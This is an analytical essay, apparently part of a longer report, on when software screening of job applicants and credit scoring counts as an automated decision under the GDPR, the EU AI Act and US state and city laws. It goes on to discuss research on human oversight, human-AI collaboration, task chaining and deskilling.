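In guidelines from 2017, European regulators tried to stop employers from getting around the word "solely" by having someone click "approve" on every rejection. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An assistant who has to reject everyone with a score below 60 lacks the authority. A manager who doesn't know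 what the score measures lacks the competence, and a recruiter who sees only the score hasn't considered all the relevant data.

Courts can examine an organisation's claim that people review its decisions. Uber made this claim about its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to do.

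The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud or when customers rated them too low, and permanently deactivated them if the low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber even during temporary suspensions. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

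Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The contract exception matters most for hiring. In their guidelines, regulators describe a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications, which can't practically find suitable candidates unless software first sifts out the irrelevant ones. They accept that an automated shortlist may be necessary there under the exception, so they agree with critics that preselection is a decision. The employer with 1,000 applications and 50 hours would have a weaker case, because its staff could at least skim each application for three minutes.

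### The SCHUFA case

The leading case on when a score counts as a decision, C-634/21, began with a refused loan in Germany. It concerned SCHUFA, a private company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will pay what they owe. The EU's highest court describes the dispute in its judgment (CJEU, 2023).

A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score, 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

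OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU considered the three conditions in Article 22. First, there had to be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision had to rest solely on automated processing, which wasn't in dispute because SCHUFA's scoring was automatic. Third, the decision had to affect the person significantly. On this condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

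The CJEU concluded that when a score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. It therefore rejected SCHUFA's defence that the bank makes the decision. On the court's reasoning, it makes little difference that the bank takes the last step if it nearly always follows the score.

The court was worried that there would be a gap in people's protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic of its score, because it wouldn't have made a decision. The bank might have to explain the logic but couldn't, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could also get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

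SCHUFA's appeal to trade secrets has since become harder to sustain. Rijo reports that in February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to submit it to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer.

### What "draws strongly" leaves open

Genicot notes that whether a score is a decision now seems to depend on what the buyer does with it. The same 85.96% could be a decision if one bank rejects everyone below 90%, but only information if another bank weighs it alongside income and savings. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how a buyer will use the score.

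The court also didn't specify how strongly a decision must draw on a score to meet its test. The finding about "almost all cases" was enough in SCHUFA, but an agreement rate can mislead. Suppose software gives low scores to 800 of 1,000 applicants. One recruiter rejects all 800 without opening their files. Another reads every file carefully and advances the 32 applicants who are suitable. She judged all 800 herself but still rejected 96% of them. A court that looked only at outcomes might decide that both recruiters had drawn strongly on the score. To distinguish them, it would need evidence of how they worked, such as the time they spent on each file or how many planted errors they caught.

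It is also debatable how far the ruling applies to an employer that runs screening software on its own applicants. No separate agency can then deny having made a decision, so the gap that worried the court is smaller, though some of it remains if the employer doesn't know how the software works. But the court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on there being a second company, so an applicant could reasonably argue that it also covers an employer's own scores.

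### Other ways to draw the line

The EU's AI Act classifies software by its use. It lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses, which carry duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The act exempts software that poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares for an assessment that a person will make. A program that translates CVs or files documents could be exempt.

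However, the exemption never covers software on the list that profiles people. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work, and scoring a CV does this almost by definition. An employer therefore can't remove the high-risk label by promising that a recruiter will read every file. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Digital Policy Alert lists these amendments as in force since 27 July 2026.

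The EU may also change Article 22 itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to let organisations use the contract exception even when a person could have taken the decision. The employer with 1,000 applications would then not lose the exception just because its staff could have skimmed them all. The proposal met resistance, and an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and welcomed the change.

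The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, after which the two will negotiate. As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies in its original form.

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. Rijo notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The rules cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A British employer no longer has to show that automatic rejection is necessary, but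 it must still tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and give them a human review if they ask.

California has two tests. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble those in the European guidelines, but California's rules are binding. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the rules must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. California's separate regulations on employment discrimination also cover software that only "facilitates" a human decision.

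In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law covering software that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. A score could count as a substantial factor if it helped someone decide and was able to change the outcome. Lawmakers postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The replacement, due to apply from January 2027, covers software that materially influences such a decision.

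New York City's hiring law requires a yearly independent bias audit and notice to candidates when software "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, software does this when its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The law therefore applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two interviewers' ratings 30% each, but not if all three count equally, although most applicants would probably get the same result either way.

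Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a check of 391 employers that found only 18 published audits and 13 notices. An outsider couldn't tell whether the others were breaking the law or had concluded that it didn't apply to them. Penalties run to $1,500 per violation (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026), but the city rarely looked for violations. In a December 2025 audit of enforcement, the state comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

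### The five arrangements under these laws

The table applies these tests to the five arrangements described at the start, assuming that each law covers the employer and that the software uses machine learning to evaluate applicants whenever it does more than prepare the file. Courts have not settled most of these combinations, so the entries are the most likely readings of the rules. The British test gives the same result as Article 22 in most cases, but it doesn't treat a score as a decision merely because the CJEU did so in SCHUFA.

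| Arrangement | Solely automated under Article 22? | High-risk under the EU AI Act? | Covered by California's privacy rules? | Covered by New York City's law? | Covered by Colorado's new law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software prepares the file | No | Usually not, unless it profiles people | No | No | Probably not |
| Software scores everyone and a person decides | Only if the review is a token or staff draw strongly on the score | Yes | Only if the reviewer fails one of the three conditions | Only if the score outweighs or overrules everything else | Yes, if the score materially influences the decision |
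| Preselection | Yes, for people it rejects | Yes | Yes, for people it rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Selective automation | Yes, for people it rejects | Yes | Yes, for people it rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Software makes the whole decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for preselection are based on the assumption that a regulator would look for human involvement in each applicant's case, not only in the process as a whole. Binns and Veale raised this issue, and the European regulators' example of the automated shortlist suggests that the assumption is correct.

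The laws differ most over software that scores everyone and leaves the decision to a person. The AI Act's test is whether the software evaluates people, which a regulator can establish from the product itself. Under Article 22 of the GDPR and California's privacy rules, a regulator has to find out what the recruiter did with each score, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence.

### Mobley v. Workday

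American applicants have no general right to a human decision, so they mostly challenge screening software under discrimination law. The best-known case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 and claimed that its algorithm had discriminated against him.

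Workday's defence resembles SCHUFA's. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The complaint plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The ruling didn't establish that the software had discriminated against anyone.

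In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to bring an age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse wider class actions, which it said could include millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

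Workday argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge its role only one job at a time. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. Genicot saw the same difficulty in SCHUFA. If the legal status of a score depends on how each buyer uses it, thousands of applicants may not be able to bring one case about the same program. The CJEU could rule more generally because the German court had already established how banks usually treated a low score.

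Workday also says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted or screened them. That may be true, but an applicant who gets only a rejection email can't tell whether the features were used. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because nearly all applicants to any large employer get a rejection or no reply. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones where the features were on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert couldn't make this comparison because the plaintiffs' data didn't include applicants' ages.

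The GDPR entitles job applicants in Europe to ask whether software screened them, which should make it easier for them to find out. The EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, announced on 11 November that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will concern automated decisions in recruitment. It will examine how employers who use screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. National authorities join voluntarily, so coverage may be uneven, but they can demand records of who opened which files, which an individual applicant would struggle to obtain.

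Discrimination law can also apply regardless of whether a person or software made the decision. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This holds whether or not a recruiter reviewed the software's output. But the rule covers only discrimination, so an applicant rejected by software for an unusual career, rather than for her age or race, may have no claim.

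### Token reviewers and harmless tools

Critics disagree about whether these tests are too narrow or too broad. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on the mistaken assumption that people can reliably oversee software's decisions. Green thinks rules against "solely" automated decisions encourage organisations to add a superficial human step, and that requiring "meaningful" involvement doesn't solve the problem if reviewers can't do what the rules require. He also warns that such rules can make flawed software look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the frontline worker who was supposed to catch them.

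A token review would take the employer with 1,000 applications little time. A recruiter who spends 15 seconds on each of the 800 rejections finishes in three hours and 20 minutes, under 7% of the available staff time. The employer can then say that a person with full authority and years of experience decided every case. This probably wouldn't satisfy the European guidelines or California's conditions, because no one can consider all the relevant data in 15 seconds. But a regulator would have to find out how long she took. Authority and competence are easier to document because they describe the reviewer, but a review can still fail simply because she had too little time.

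Green would instead require public agencies to justify the software before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, then submit this evidence to public review. A welfare agency that will use the same program on 100,000 claims could reasonably run such a test, but a firm with five vacancies could hardly do so. The firm's software supplier could test the program for many clients at once, but the results wouldn't show whether this firm's recruiters oversee it attentively.

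Others worry that broad tests burden harmless tools. Suppose a small employer uses a ranking program only to sort 60 applications, all of which its recruiter then reads. Another employer uses the same program to reject 800 people unread. Both are using a high-risk system under the AI Act. The supplier bears most of the compliance costs, but it will pass some of them on, and employers also have their own duties. The first employer may give up a useful tool, or decide that if it has to comply anyway, it might as well let the program reject people too.

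A narrow test, which covers only decisions made without real human review, gives employers a reason to keep a human reader, because real review spares them some legal duties. It also tempts them to pretend that a person reviewed the applications. A broad test, which also covers software that assists a recruiter, removes that temptation, but also the reward for reading every application. The EU partly avoids this choice by using both. The AI Act's duties will apply to scoring software whatever the recruiter does, while Article 22 of the GDPR adds protections for people whom software rejects on its own, so employers still gain something by reading every application properly. But neither law makes employers publish how many applications no person read, so applicants can't compare employers on this before they apply.

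## Whether support turns into replacement as software improves

Legal duties to review software's decisions will be hard to defend if the software becomes so accurate that a reviewer adds nothing. Support for human judgement would then be only a stage towards replacement. In the fact-checking experiment, a leading model of mid-2026 left far fewer statements worth giving to people than an older one, which is some reason to expect this. People may stay useful for longer where they know things the software doesn't, but only if they combine that knowledge sensibly with its advice.

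### What the software adds to what a person knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who knows something about a case, sees a recommendation from software and then makes an estimate. The recommendation's added value is how much her estimate would improve if she combined it perfectly with her own knowledge. The penalty is how much worse her estimate is because she combines the two badly. If the penalty is larger than the added value, she would do better without the software.

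A program's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to an expert's judgement. In one of Amin and colleagues' examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient and they relied on different evidence, the chance is 83%. But a program that reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing to her opinion, however accurate it is in tests.

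The penalty in the model arises because the person, like the radiologists described earlier, treats the recommendation as independent of her own opinion and so double-counts the information they share. Its size depends on the overlap, the share of the software's information that she already has.

Suppose a recruiter is estimating how well an applicant would do a job. She knows 20 equally useful facts about him, and her general knowledge of applicants is as useful as another 20. The software bases its recommendation on five such facts, three of which she already knows, so the overlap is 60%. She treats all five as new, so she counts three of them twice. On a scale where her average squared error without software is 100, perfect use of the recommendation would reduce it to 97.8. Double-counting adds 2.9, raising her error to 100.7, slightly higher than without the recommendation.

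The table applies Amin and colleagues' formulas to this recruiter as the software gains facts. Lower numbers are better, and she scores 100 without software. A dash means the software would have to share more than her 20 facts.

| Facts the software has | Software alone | Recruiter with software, 40% overlap | Recruiter with software, 60% overlap | Recruiter with software, 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
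| 5 | 160.0 | 96.8 | 100.7 | 104.7 |
| 15 | 114.3 | 88.6 | 96.5 | 104.5 |
| 25 | 88.9 | 80.5 | 89.9 | 99.4 |
| 35 | 72.7 | 73.2 | – | – |

With an overlap of 40%, she and the software together do better than either alone, even if the software is weak, until it has about 34 facts. After that, the software does better without her. The same pattern holds for any overlap below 50%.

With an overlap of 60%, weak software makes her judgements worse. Software with more than eight facts improves them, but once it has about 24, it does better without her. Support is therefore the best arrangement only between those two points.

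With an overlap of 80%, support is never best. The recruiter should work alone until the software has as many facts as she does, and then the software should decide alone. The same is true for any overlap above 75% in this example.

Under all three patterns, software deciding alone eventually does better than a recruiter who uses it, but only because she keeps double-counting. If she combined the information perfectly, she would never do worse than the software. With 35 facts and an overlap of 40%, her error would be 69.6, compared with 72.7 for the software alone. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training people to avoid the mistake and building software that predicts what people miss. An employer could also show recruiters which parts of a recommendation come from the CV they have just read and which come from a test result they haven't seen.

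### What the result depends on

Amin and colleagues assume that people don't get better at using the software, and leave gradual learning to later work. Recruiters may well learn slowly, because they get little feedback.

The model also keeps the overlap constant as the software improves. The software draws more facts at random from the same pool, so the share of them that the recruiter also knows stays steady. A new source of information can change that share. For example, software that begins to interview applicants may obtain information that only the recruiter used to have.

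Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable, but their result also requires the pool of facts the software can find to be large enough. Suppose the overlap is 40% and the software can never find more than 30 facts, which is short of the 34 it needs. Even with all 30, its error is 80.0, compared with 76.7 for the recruiter who uses it, even after counting the effect of double-counting. If much of what matters about an applicant never enters the software's data, support can last indefinitely.

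However, the model leaves out the cost of the recruiter's time. With 25 facts and an overlap of 40%, she reduces the error from 88.9 to 80.5, and an employer may not think this is worth 15 minutes per application. The employer could then replace her well before the software alone is more accurate than she is with its help.

Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap to future work, so it is unclear which pattern fits hiring. The overlap is probably high when a recruiter and a program read the same CV. If so, the common practice of showing the recruiter a score beside the CV may be worse than letting either of them decide alone. She would add more new information by phoning the applicant or a former employer.

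### Why a firm may automate a step that people do better

Amin and colleagues consider one decision at a time, but in an office each decision is part of a sequence. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm may give software a step that people do better, because software already handles the steps around it and a person then has to check only the final result.

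Suppose a recruiter extracts the facts from an application, judges whether the applicant's experience is relevant, and writes an assessment. By hand, extracting and writing take five minutes each, and judging takes two. Software always extracts and writes correctly, but it judges correctly only 80% of the time. Each time she uses it, she spends two minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and she repeats this if the result is wrong.

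Judging an application herself takes her two minutes, while using software for that step alone would take 2.5 minutes on average. Doing all three steps herself, at two minutes each, takes six minutes. But if the software does all three in one run, she checks only the finished assessment, which takes 2.5 minutes on average. The firm therefore saves 3.5 minutes per application by automating all three steps, including judging, which she does better. It would still save time even if the software judged correctly only 40% of the time.

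This calculation holds only if her final check catches every mistake, which is also an assumption in Demirer and colleagues' model. In practice, a well-written assessment may leave out a relevant job, and she would have to reread the CV to notice. Worse, if the run ends in a shortlist, the applicants the software wrongly rejected aren't on it for her to check.

Chains can also make the change from support to replacement sudden. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps, a short one that needs a skilled worker and a slow one that is simple, and rate the software's quality from 0 to 1. Below 0.25, people do both steps at a cost of 18. Between 0.25 and 0.77, software helps with the simple step, and the cost falls gradually to about 12.5. Above 0.77, the cheapest arrangement is for software to do both steps under a single, less skilled worker, and the cost drops quickly towards 2.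 Many improvements in the software could hardly affect the skilled worker before one more small improvement causes her to lose her step.

The order of the work matters too, because software can chain steps together only when the steps it does well are adjacent. Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing, where research and slides are both done before the class, with tutoring, where such work alternates with questions to the student. Screening applications resembles preparing a lecture, since extracting, scoring and ranking all come before anyone speaks to the applicant. Interviewing is more like tutoring. Demirer and colleagues expect that once AI is good enough at tutoring, it may take over the whole activity instead of parts of it, and the same could happen to interviews.

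Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of chaining in practice. They combined a list of tasks in 872 American occupations with data on which tasks people did with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When they compared similar tasks in different occupations, a task was 4 to 13 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was too. They don't claim that one caused the other, and they relied on a language model to put the tasks in order. The average run of AI tasks was only 1.45 tasks long, but the usage data are from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how long the chains had become by late 2026.

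### Losing skill through lack of practice

People may also become easier to replace because they get worse at their work. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about factories and aircraft that a computer controlled, with a human operator taking over when something went wrong. Skills fade when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Yet operators have to take over when conditions are unusual and the job needs more skill than normal.

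Bainbridge also observed that the operators of the time had learned by running the process themselves. The automated systems were "riding on their skills", and the next generation of operators would never get the same practice. A recruiter who sorted CVs by hand for ten years can probably recognise a strange rejection, but someone who has only seen shortlists may not.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths. The date of each examination then determined whether doctors used the software. In examinations without it, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics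 introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study compared about three months before the change with three months after it, so something else may have changed in the meantime. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced growths found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors seem to have mainly missed less dangerous ones.

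A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
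| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it, though three of the less experienced doctors did so few examinations at the end that the trial could have missed a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. That wouldn't help an employer much, because its recruiters, like the Polish doctors, would still use software for most of their work, and would judge the difficult applications without it.

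Evidence from other fields is also mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research on pilots in which automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened the ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade, but the kind that did is the one recruiters depend on. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

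In the earlier example, replacement would come sooner if the recruiter lost skill. With an overlap of 40%, the software did better without her once it had about 34 facts. If lack of practice made her lose five of the facts that only she knew, the software would do better without her once it had 25.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. An employer could likewise have recruiters judge a batch of applications each week without seeing the scores. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) notes that keeping a worker involved builds her skill for later but makes the results worse now if she is less accurate than the AI. An employer may be reluctant to accept worse results if its recruiters are likely to take their skill to another firm.

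### Smaller budgets and more applications

Software can replace more human judgement without improving, if the employer cuts staff hours or receives more applications. The small employer described earlier had 300 applications, and software reduced its recruiter's work from 20 hours to six. Suppose the employer cuts her hours to six instead of letting her take more care, and applications double the following year. Reading a fifth of them and checking the rest would now take 12 hours. If she stops checking rejections, she can read 90 of the 600 applications, or 15%, in her six hours, and nobody looks at the other 510.

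The pressure to cut hours is easiest to see in call centres. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) cites industry price guides, some from sellers of the technology, that put a human agent in India at roughly 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a professionally managed AI voice agent at 4 to 9. The paper also reports that India's top IT firms added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. AI may not be the main reason, but with fewer junior posts, fewer people can learn the work by starting in them.

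These savings may not last. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. But an employer that has already dismissed its screeners would have to hire and train new ones before it could return to human screening.

Growth in applications is less predictable. If they rise by 64%, as they have at British graduate employers since 2022/3, an employer that can read 200 of its 1,000 applications will be able to read only 200 of 1,640, or 12%.

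### What keeps people in the decision

People are hardest to replace where they can find out things the software can't, as the Swedish caseworkers did by asking jobseekers about their plans. But by late 2026 AI interviews were common, so software was asking questions too. Recruiters will keep this advantage only for information applicants or former employers would give to a person but not to a program.

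Liability gives organisations another reason to keep someone in charge. Ravindran and colleagues give the example of Indian company audits, which an accountant must sign. An accountant who answers for mistakes has good reason to check the work. But Ravindran and colleagues also describe the accountant's remaining role in routine bookkeeping as largely validating what AI has prepared. The person who signs is responsible for the work but may have judged very little of it. Liability could even favour replacement if software becomes clearly more accurate than people, because an employer might have to explain why it let a recruiter overrule the software.

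Lawmakers can relax or repeal other legal duties, and Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22. If software keeps improving, employers will have a stronger argument for relaxing such rules elsewhere.

Public opinion may be a more durable reason to keep people involved. Bainbridge expected people always to have a substantial role, partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them. More than 40 years later, the American job seekers surveyed about hiring systems still wanted a human involved, though they cared much less whether that human saw every applicant. Public pressure may therefore keep a person involved in the final choice without ensuring that anyone reads most applications.

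Organisations also withdraw automation that fails. Ravindran and colleagues cite the payments company Klarna, which automated too much of its customer service and then reversed course. They chose their cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such reversals happen. Customers who get a useless answer can complain or leave, and the company soon notices. An employer gets no such warning from applicants it wrongly rejects, so it could use poor screening software for years.

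An employer that withdraws its software needs people who can take over. If it has used the software for ten years, many of its recruiters may never have sorted applications themselves.
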